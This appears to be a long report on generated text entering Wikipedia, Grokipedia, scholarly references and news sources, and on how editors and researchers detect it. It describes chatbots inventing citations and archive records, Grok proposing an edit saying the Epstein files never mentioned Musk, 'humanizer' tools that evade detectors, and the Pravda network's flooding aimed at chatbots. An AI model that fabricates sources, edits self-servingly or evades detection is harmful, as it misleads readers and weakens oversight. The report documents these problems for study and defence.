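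They expected to find references to books and papers that did not exist, but only 7% of the articles, about a dozen, had any. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that the cited sources did not contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. The sources were usually real and relevant to the subject.

An invented reference is easier to detect than a real one that doesn't support the claim. The link doesn't work, library catalogues don't list the title, and an editor can confirm this in a few minutes without knowing the subject. But suppose Wikipedia's article on Orrin Falls gives 1851 as the founding date and cites page 212 of a real history of the county. To check it, an editor has to find the book, which may be out of print, and read the page. If page 212 is about railways, the date could still be right,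 because it might appear on another page or in another book. The editor must then research the town's founding or delete a sentence that may be true.

In the meantime, the sentence is also less likely to be questioned because it has a reference. Wikipedia's editors look for unsourced claims and mark them, and readers learn to distrust them, but a sentence with a page number gets less attention. Most of the edits that Wiki Education reversed had looked acceptable on a quick reading, and its staff spent far longer repairing the articles than the students had probably spent making the edits.

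Wiki Education gives no failure rate for the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag, and students misattributed facts long before 2022. Its data therefore show that flagged articles are very unreliable, but not how much worse they are than ordinary beginners' work. The flagged articles also came from chatbots in use between late 2022 and mid-2025, and models have improved since then. Ross said in September 2026 that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down".

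From the fall term of 2025, Wiki Education checked its participants' edits, including those to practice pages, in near real time with the AI-text detector Pangram. The system automatically emailed anyone whose text was flagged. It sent 1,406 of these alerts in the second half of the year, 314 of them about live articles. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add generated text to articles, but 5% did. Staff, teachers or other editors removed all the flagged text.

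Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), covers the next half-year. The share of student work that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and has since dropped to just above 10%, with most of the flagged work on practice pages. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff now remove it and ask the student to match each claim with the passage it came from. Students who can do that may put the text back.

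The emails and training probably caused much of the decline, but every student got them, so there is no comparison group. The 25% was also only a projection. Students who knew about the detector had a reason to run their text through a "humanizer", a program that rewords generated text to evade detectors. Wiki Education acknowledges it has no good way to measure how much generated text Pangram misses.

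### How editors find and remove it

Volunteers do most of the removal on English Wikipedia. A few of them set up WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 after noticing unnatural prose that showed clear signs of a chatbot, as 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* recounts. The project's guide recommends starting from a suspicious sentence and checking whether the reference supports it. The volunteer then looks up who added the sentence and reads that person's other recent contributions, because someone who pasted in one generated paragraph has often pasted in more. The next step is to talk to the person. Volunteers can take cases they can't resolve alone to a public noticeboard.

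Software now catches some of the text earlier. Since December 2025 a filter has logged edits that look generated, and in September 2026 editors added another filter for references that seem to come from a chatbot. Text copied from chatbots often contains hidden markers. English Wikipedia's editing page has warned users who paste text containing them since 24 September 2026, and the same warning has appeared in the other language editions since 8 October.

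In August 2025, editors adopted a speedy deletion rule, G15, for the most obvious cases of AI-generated text. Deleting a disputed article normally takes a week of discussion, but under G15 an administrator can skip the discussion if the article contains phrases that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about", according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Plainly bogus references are the other main ground for deletion under the rule. A high score from an AI detector is not enough. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that editors need to be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can produce them.

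G15 targets text that its contributor never read through. Most of the articles in Wiki Education's sample would have survived it, since they cited real publications on the right subject. To deal with such articles, editors had to restrict model use itself. On 24 November 2025 they adopted a short guideline against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

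Editors voted 44 to 2 in March 2026 to replace it. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking that the model has added nothing of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, the kind of work OKA does. Because this is a guideline, editors have some room to make other exceptions.

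A ban does not remove the text people have already added, and checking thousands of old edits sentence by sentence would take more time than the volunteers have. By June 2026 English Wikipedia therefore had another guideline, for what it calls "presumptive removal". Once editors establish that someone has repeatedly added generated text, they can remove that person's contributions without reviewing each one.

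Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows removal only if the contributor has been blocked for using AI, is inactive, or has admitted the use and agreed to a clean-up, or if editors agree on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. A blocked contributor must have had time to appeal, usually about a week. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. The guideline treats text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as very unlikely to be AI-generated, so older contributions are normally not removed on these grounds.

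If the contributor is the only significant author of an article, an editor can propose the whole article for deletion. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes it. Anyone can reverse a presumptive removal, but must first review the text and its sources and take responsibility for them. Editors normally have to look into a doubtful sentence before removing it, but in these cases whoever wants to keep the text has to check it.

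Editors chose a narrower measure for OKA translators. If a translator gets four justified warnings within six months for text that its sources do not support, they will be blocked after one more example. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing vouches for it.

Each language edition makes its own rules. The Chinese edition has a similar clean-up project, although 林 notes that parts of it are still placeholders. The recent effort on the French edition concerns sources. In *IA et faux médias*, Truong (2026) announced that Wikimédia France, the French Wikimedia association, was working with Next on a moderation tool aimed at references to generated news sites. After removing such a reference, editors also have to find a better source for the sentence that relied on it or delete the sentence.

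### Objections to the rules

Any of these procedures can affect someone who wrote every word unaided, because people use the same stock phrases as models. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Bans Use Of AI-Generated Content* notes that the March guideline gives no method for identifying generated text, though it states that style alone is not proof. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90% of the time when judging whether a model had written an article.

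Like detectors, human judges can wrongly tag many pages as AI-generated when most pages are human-written. If 15 of every 100 new pages were generated and editors judged all 100 with that accuracy, almost four in ten tags would be wrong. In practice, editors mostly examine pages that already look odd, which lowers the share of wrong tags.

The usual reply is that editors judge the text by its sources and do not need to settle who wrote it. Wiki Education gives this answer to students who insist that the work is their own. If the cited sources support the facts, the text can go back into the article. A wrongly suspected student loses some time, and the article ends up with better references. In a survey, 87% of responding teachers whose students had received alerts found them somewhat or very useful.

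This reply works less well for presumptive removal, which lets editors remove text without checking its sources. The guideline also counts anyone with five or fewer article edits in the past 30 days as inactive. That describes most casual contributors, who may not return in time to object. Editors must still link to a discussion of the person's edits that justifies the removal, and the text can be restored later, but only if someone cares enough about the article to check the sources.

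Detectors also make mistakes. In Wiki Education's programs, Pangram wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines, so staff turned off the alert emails for those exercises and sent the detector only plain prose. They found it highly accurate on finished paragraphs, and it flagged none of the student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's release. Pangram provides its service to Wiki Education for free, so an independent evaluation would be more persuasive.

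In 2023 Wikipedia's community considered banning generated text but judged a ban too harsh, because models made editors more productive. Wiki Education's experience suggests that editors can get much of this benefit without letting a model write. In its fall 2025 survey of students in seven classes, 87% of the 102 responses described AI as helpful, mainly for finding gaps in articles and locating sources. None reported using it to draft text, which they had been told not to do. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, thinks it is too early to let models edit articles directly. In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that newer models invent less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

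A ban on machine translation would hurt small editions most, because they have too few volunteers to write many articles themselves. English Wikipedia's rules allow translation, though, and do not bind other editions. A small edition needs someone who can read the translated text. A Welsh or Basque editor who corrects a machine draft may finish several articles in the time it would take to write one. In Greenlandic, a single administrator was trying to correct everyone else's drafts, and more translation only meant more to delete. OKA has proposed using a second model to compare each translation with the original, in addition to human review. In a major language, that could catch a swapped source or an added sentence, but it would be much less dependable in a language that both models had learned partly from bad translations.

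### What deletion does not undo

If a Wikipedia editor reverses an edit that added generated text, the text remains in the page's history, where anyone can read it, and in the dumps that include past revisions. If an administrator deletes the whole page, the page and its history disappear from public view and from later dumps, but dumps that people downloaded before the deletion still contain them.

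Copies of generated text can remain elsewhere after Wikipedia's editors remove it. Wikipedia's license allows anyone to republish its articles, and many mirror sites do. Some update their copies regularly, while others leave them unchanged for years. Deletionpedia, a site that is now inactive, automatically collected articles that Wikipedia had deleted. The Wayback Machine and Common Crawl may also hold copies. Someone who finds the text in any of these places will usually see no sign that Wikipedia's editors later rejected it.

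How far a page spreads depends partly on how long it stays up. An article deleted within a day may never reach a dump or a crawl. A student article from spring 2023 that Wiki Education's staff removed in August 2025 had been public for more than two years, long enough for well over a dozen Common Crawl collections to include it. Models trained on those collections keep whatever they learned from it.

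Wikipedia keeps a public log of deletions, with each page's title, the date and the administrator's reason. A developer could use the log to remove deleted articles from an old crawl before training a model on it, and a historian could use it to check whether a page on a mirror site had been deleted from Wikipedia. The log would not help with a newspaper story that had already repeated a date from a deleted article in different words.

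## An encyclopedia written by a model: Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, launched the AI-generated encyclopedia Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, while Wikipedia's volunteers were tightening their rules against generated text. It opened with about 885,000 articles. By August 2026 its home page showed more than 6 million, close to the size of English Wikipedia. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles, picks their sources and decides which corrections to accept.

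### The plan to rewrite and retrain

In June 2025 Musk said on the social network X that xAI would use its next version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain the model on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data take in too much garbage.

The founding date in the Orrin Falls story was changed unintentionally. Under Musk's plan, one company's model would label statements in the record as errors and deliberately replace them, and the next model would be trained on the replacements. If Grok wrongly "corrected" 1868 to 1851, the right date would be missing from the training data of a model trained only on the rewritten text.

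Grokipedia is the part of this plan that outsiders can inspect. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk said on a podcast before the launch that Grok would research whatever was publicly available, correct Wikipedia's articles and add context. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) quotes Musk's account of the instructions to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* (December 2025) reports an ambition to preserve the text in space.

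Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has retrained Grok on the rewritten articles. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) notes that the company does not disclose what is in Grok's training data.

### Who can change an article

Readers can edit most Wikipedia articles themselves, but they can only suggest changes to Grokipedia. A reader highlights a passage, describes the change in a form and can add sources. Grok approves or rejects the suggestion, and each article has a public log of suggestions and outcomes. In the first few months, Grok made half of its decisions within about three minutes.

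Grok also makes suggestions to itself. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, analyzed the log for CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three quarters of the total. It accepted about two thirds of them, slightly less than the 70% it accepted from people. Some of its suggestions were bad. Files about Jeffrey Epstein released on 30 January 2026 mentioned Musk several times, but the next day Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him.

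Editing then stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, checked 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the three months before their August article. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including several asking Grokipedia to mention that SpaceX had gone public on 12 June. To rule out unlogged changes, they compared Wayback Machine captures of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found that none had changed. Editing resumed in late September, followed by a redesign, which IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported on 1 October.

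Past decisions recorded in the log can also change. On 14 March xAI seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia at once. The software ties each suggestion to the passage that the reader highlighted, and where it could no longer find the passage, it changed old approvals to rejections. Ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales were approved in launch week. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to contain the changes. DiResta and Robertson could detect this only because the Tow Center had saved the earlier log. To read a Grokipedia article as it stood in February 2026, a historian needs a copy that someone saved at the time, whereas Wikipedia keeps old versions under its history tab.

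### How much comes from Wikipedia

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of the site, in Grokipedia's first week and matched them by title with English Wikipedia. Of these articles, 56% were labeled in a footer as adapted from Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the Wikimedia organization.

To measure how closely the texts matched, they cut each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens. A model turned every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they compared the lists by cosine similarity:

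similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists treated as vectors, and identical chunks score 1. Articles with the footer averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77. Two people writing independently about the same power station would also score well above zero, so the 0.77 average does not prove copying. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India is better evidence. It had no footer, but it opened with the same sentences as Wikipedia's article, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

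A reader who finds the same date in both encyclopedias therefore often has just one source. The reader can rarely tell this from the references, because only about one Grokipedia citation in 100,000 went to Wikipedia or its sister sites. More recent versions of Grokipedia appear to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text, according to Mehdizadeh and colleagues.

### Which sources each encyclopedia cites

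Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed. They rate some as "generally reliable" and others as "generally unreliable", and have blacklisted a few. Triedman and Mantzarlis used the list to compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia. The figure for Wikipedia's articles on controversial topics comes from DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
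|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, only articles without the Wikipedia footer | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| The same, only controversial topics | 2.0% | 21.7% |

The last three rows partly reflect the length of Grokipedia's articles, which had about twice as many citations and so more chances to include a bad one. The share of articles citing a blacklisted site was nine times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but such sites' share of all citations was less than four times as large. The blacklist also reflects the judgment of Wikipedia's editors, which Musk disputes. But ratings that other researchers compiled from several expert sources gave a similar result, with the lowest-rated sites making up three times as large a share of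 citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

Grokipedia also cited Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to X users' shared conversations with the chatbot. In one, a user asked for "some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok gave a long answer that it labeled partly speculative, and Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cited the conversation for a claim near the beginning. In this form of citogenesis, the model's earlier output is the direct source for its later output, with no newspaper article in between. Such citations were rare, about one in 40,000.

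Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied what kinds of institution each encyclopedia relies on. They first published the study in December 2025 and revised it with new data in October 2026. They matched 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. News and academic work together made up 70% of Wikipedia's citations. News accounted for 30.9% of citations on Grokipedia, compared with 43.5% on Wikipedia, and the academic share was little more than a third of Wikipedia's. The share of user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's, and the share of publications by charities and think tanks was 2.7 times Wikipedia's.

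This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found many more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains than among Wikipedia's. But they classified domains, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the works cited, so only the latter counted a scholarly biography scanned on the Internet Archive as academic. Wikipedia's editors cite many such books.

In articles on history and society, academic sources made up 36% of citations in the average Wikipedia article and 14% in its Grokipedia counterpart. The mix of sources differed most in pairs of articles such as those on the Holocaust, the American Revolutionary War, George Washington and Joan of Arc, and was nearly the same in those on Switzerland and the iPod. A government census can be better evidence than a journal article, so a smaller share of academic sources doesn't necessarily mean worse evidence. Some sources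 were also hard to classify. A second model agreed with the first model's classifications on 82% of a test sample, and where the models disagreed, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time.

### Slant and accuracy

In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rewriting changed the story or only its tone. They took 395 popular articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories from Grokipedia's launch version. They used a program to reduce the sentences to relations of the form "A supports B" or "A attacks B", then compared the resulting networks. The networks were largely the same in both encyclopedias, and more than three quarters of the people and organizations had nearly the same balance of friendly and hostile relations.

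A language model then labeled each sentence in the introductions as praising, conflict-focused or neither. The two sites' scores were moderately correlated, at 0.41 to 0.65. The exceptions were mostly American politicians and activists. Grokipedia's introductions on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth had more praise and less about controversy than Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed the reverse for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, and for the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, though they picked those two entries because the sites differed so much on them.

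*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of six article pairs that had similar results. Both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framing, but Grokipedia was modestly and consistently further right. At launch, then, Grokipedia mostly repeated Wikipedia's account but differed in its assessment of some living politicians. The March rewrite may have changed that.

The evidence on accuracy is thinner and comes mainly from people who checked entries on subjects they knew well. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography of him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. Only seven of the 32 were pure inventions. A second entry merged Adair with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. The original entry on DiResta contained the false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets.

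PolitiFact found that Grokipedia cited real sources that did not support its sentences, a fault Wiki Education had also found in student articles. For example, Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist gave May 2021 as the date of her father's death and cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian rock songs. None of these checks used a random sample, so they cannot give an error rate for Grokipedia's 6 million articles.

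### Readers and rival chatbots

The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, making it about the 11,000th most visited site in the world. Grokipedia's own counter records over 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama alone. At June's rate, the whole site would have had fewer visits than that since its launch. Automated programs may account for many of those views.

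More people may read Grokipedia's text through other companies' chatbots. In January 2026 *The Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, a model from xAI's competitor OpenAI, more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times. It did so on obscure subjects, including Iranian institutions, but not when the reporters prompted it to repeat well-known falsehoods. DiResta and Robertson report that in March 2026 Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many.

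These counts show that xAI's text reaches its rivals' answers by retrieval, but not how many of the answers were wrong or whether Grokipedia is in the rivals' training data. From late April to late September, nobody could remove a false claim from these answers by getting the Grokipedia page corrected. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge* reports that Taha Yasseri, who wrote *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025) with Saeedeh Mohammadi, warned that citing such a source could reinforce existing errors because "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

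### The case for a rival encyclopedia

Musk considers Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's two founders, objects to its list of disapproved sources and its practice of settling disputes by consensus. Research gives the complaint some support, having found Wikipedia broadly neutral but less so in articles on politics. If Wikipedia's editors exclude a newspaper as a source, views that appear mainly in that newspaper will be hard to cite, however many people hold them.

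Supporters can also point to speed and coverage. No group of volunteers could answer most suggestions in three minutes or write 5 million articles in under a year. Adair would give Grok's prose a D but thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from its ability to find details on obscure websites. Wikipedia's article on him was accurate but dwelt on trivial events and included no criticism of his work. DiResta and Robertson describe many Grokipedia articles as thorough and well structured. The five-month freeze weakens the argument from speed, though, because the company could stop all revision without telling anyone.

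The critics' main objection would apply even if Grokipedia had no slant. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that it is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". xAI controls the model that writes the articles, the model that judges complaints and the log that records them. When Wikipedia's editors disagree about a massacre or an election, their arguments stay on a public talk page. A later historian can read what the losing side said and use it to challenge a biased article. Grok settles such conflicts while generating the text, and the reader sees only the result.

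Competition from Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, whose study Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarize, tracked 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies before and after Grokipedia's launch. After the launch, biographies that also had a Grokipedia version drew more readers and more human editing, and editing increased more where the two versions differed more.

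## Invented references and planted articles in the scholarly and news record

Encyclopedias take much of their evidence from journals, books and news sites, whether volunteers or a model write the articles. Researchers have studied two ways false material enters those sources. Authors publish references that a language model invented, and propaganda networks publish so many articles that search engines and chatbots pick some up.

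### How a paper that nobody wrote gains citations

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh and edits an academic journal, came across a submission that cited him for a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he had published in the journal named in the citation and had worked on the subjects in the title. A web search turned up the same title with a different year, a different journal and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom Williamson has written other work.

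A model can easily invent a reference because references have a fixed form, and the model only has to fill each slot with something probable. References to a famous paper recur throughout the training data, so the probable words are often the right ones. On a narrower subject, a model may combine a real specialist's name with that person's usual keywords and a suitable journal. A study summarized in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* found that the versions of one invented reference recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways.

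Nobody knows whether a model produced the first version of the reference. Aaron Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, found that some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay writes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that a person may have garbled a real reference, although the papers came from such poor sources that their dates could be wrong.

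Once an author has published an invented reference, an index can give it an entry. Google Scholar tries to match each reference in the papers it covers to a document. If it finds none, it may create a stub from the reference, marked "CITATION". Stubs are useful for real works that exist only in print, but they also collect citations, and the phantom reference had 43. Library software can spread the entry further by turning the reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request the item.

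Later authors who see an entry with 43 citations may assume that the paper exists and cite it themselves. Chatbots that search the web can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper, it said the paper existed and pointed to another journal's page that cited it. This is circular sourcing, as with the Brazilian aardvark, except that a chatbot did the checking. The study that Digital Humanities Now summarizes also examined ten AI-generated essays on the phantom paper's subject. About 9% of their references were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom reference. Some citations of the phantom may therefore have been invented independently rather than copied from other papers.

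### How many references are invented

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of invented references. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, posted before peer review on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest were a sample from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal papers. A program searched for each reference's title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar.

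Some references to real works will always fail to match, because they contain typing errors or because no database lists the work. Zhao and colleagues took the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. The excess rose most steeply from mid-2024, and they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates a total but does not identify which references are fake. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so Williamson's phantom would probably have been counted as real.

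Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked individual references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes their letter to *The Lancet* about the work. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Topaz told the Chinese business reporter 林 that the system was 91% accurate. Review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rest, had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers.

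*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, describes an analysis of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, done with Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker. The company's tool ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6% of the full sample. If that rate held across the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

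Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for invented references at three conferences on language technology. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, after three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education, where manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented.

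| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references, 2020–2025 | Share of references in August 2025: SSRN 1.91%, arXiv 0.39%, PubMed Central 0.27%, bioRxiv 0.21% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97 million references with a DOI or PubMed number | 1 paper in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 65 publications, or 1.6% |
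| Sakai and colleagues | Nearly 18,000 conference papers, 2024–2025 | 0.3% of papers in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
| Ansari | Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 53 papers, or about 1% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers | 30 references in 14 papers; at the largest conference, 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026 |

Rates among submissions can be much higher. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 manuscripts in January 2026 over fake references. At ICLR, another AI conference, a screening tool flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 references, in about 1,000 manuscripts. Many such flags turn out to be harmless formatting errors.

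The two largest studies found very different rates. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The figure for early 2026 in Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* letter, as 林 reports it, was 56.9 per 10,000, about a twenty-fourth as many. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI (the permanent identifier a publisher assigns to a paper) or a PubMed number, which many invented references lack. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real works whose titles a model had reworded. All the studies that compare years found a steep rise, which is better established than any single rate.

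These counts don't prove that a model invented any given reference. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated papers, may account for some of them. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of models. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. Invented references add to the apparent importance of scholars who are already prominent, and real references in the same papers also favored them.

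### Real works that do not support the claim

A paper can also cite a real work for a claim that does not appear in that work, as most of the flagged student articles on Wikipedia did. Tay points out that database checks cannot catch such citations.

No one has measured this fault on the scale of Zhao and colleagues' count, and it is older than language models. Tay cites a 2003 study by Simkin and Roychowdhury, which estimated that only about 20% of authors had read the papers they cited. Mohammad Hosseini, a research-ethics specialist at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations are the "bigger and more important problem" and that nobody can yet detect them reliably.

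In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. The systems produced more invalid references when the instructions demanded references more strictly, and more often made unsupported claims when the instructions were looser. A fall in invented references would therefore not be enough to show that papers had become more reliable, since unsupported claims may have partly replaced them.

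### Requests for records that never existed

Readers take invented references to libraries and ask for the sources. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds major archives on war and humanitarian work, warned in its *Important notice* that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples of invented sources, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

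Sarah Falls, who heads researcher services at the Library of Virginia, estimates that ChatGPT wrote 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. beSpacific's *Librarians Aren’t Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* quotes her as saying that some of these questions cite invented books or original documents. The 15% includes all the questions she attributes to ChatGPT, so the share that ask for something nonexistent must be smaller. No survey has measured such requests across many archives.

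Falls added that it is much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist. A librarian can test the reference to Williamson's article by opening the named issue of the journal and checking pages 279 to 296. Suppose someone asks the county archive for an 1867 letter from the owner of the Orrin Falls sawmill. Only one copy would ever have existed. Archives often catalogue papers by the box or folder, so the letter could be in the building without appearing in the catalogue, or it could be in the wrong box.

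A little probability shows the difference. Let p be the chance, before searching, that the record exists, and s the chance that a search would find it if it did. After a failed search, the chance that it exists is

p × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p × s)

If a cited item has a 50% chance of existing and a search that is 99% reliable, as with a journal issue, doesn't find it, the chance falls to 1%. If the search would find a misfiled or uncatalogued letter only 70% of the time, the chance is still 23% after it finds nothing. The archivist can lower it by opening more boxes, but each one takes staff time, while the chatbot produced the reference in seconds.

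Even then, the reader may not accept the answer. According to heise online's *Fabricated Source Information Burdens Archives and Libraries*, the ICRC gave assurance in its statement that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information. Suspicion of withholding could itself harm archives about wars and prisoners, because governments and armies have concealed records in the past.

### Articles published for crawlers and chatbots

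Invented references are mostly accidents, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites run from Moscow, plants articles deliberately. It had about 150 sites in early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and a report in the AI Incident Database puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators and writes almost nothing itself, so it doesn't depend on language models for its text.

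Few people read the sites directly. One of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots instead of human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", meaning mass publication intended to influence what language models learn or retrieve.

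NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the idea in March 2025 by questioning ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about one response in three, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network's pages in places that people trust more, including Wikipedia's references and the Community Notes that X users add to correct misleading posts.

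Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much less disinformation. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025). The commentary's author tried two of NewsGuard's false stories on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called them false and linked to fact-checks.

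Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because both teams chose questions they expected to cause trouble. The samples were small, and all the tests were run in 2025 on models that developers have since replaced. The audits also looked only at answers, so they do not establish that the articles changed any model's parameters. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot retrieved it, but a repeated claim without a link could come from retrieval or training.

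The two teams also explain the failures differently. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. They think a chatbot cites a Kremlin-linked site because it found little else. If flooding the web worked in general, such sites should also turn up in answers about events that major newspapers cover thoroughly. The remedy for a data void is additional reliable reporting, whereas successful flooding would require filtering.

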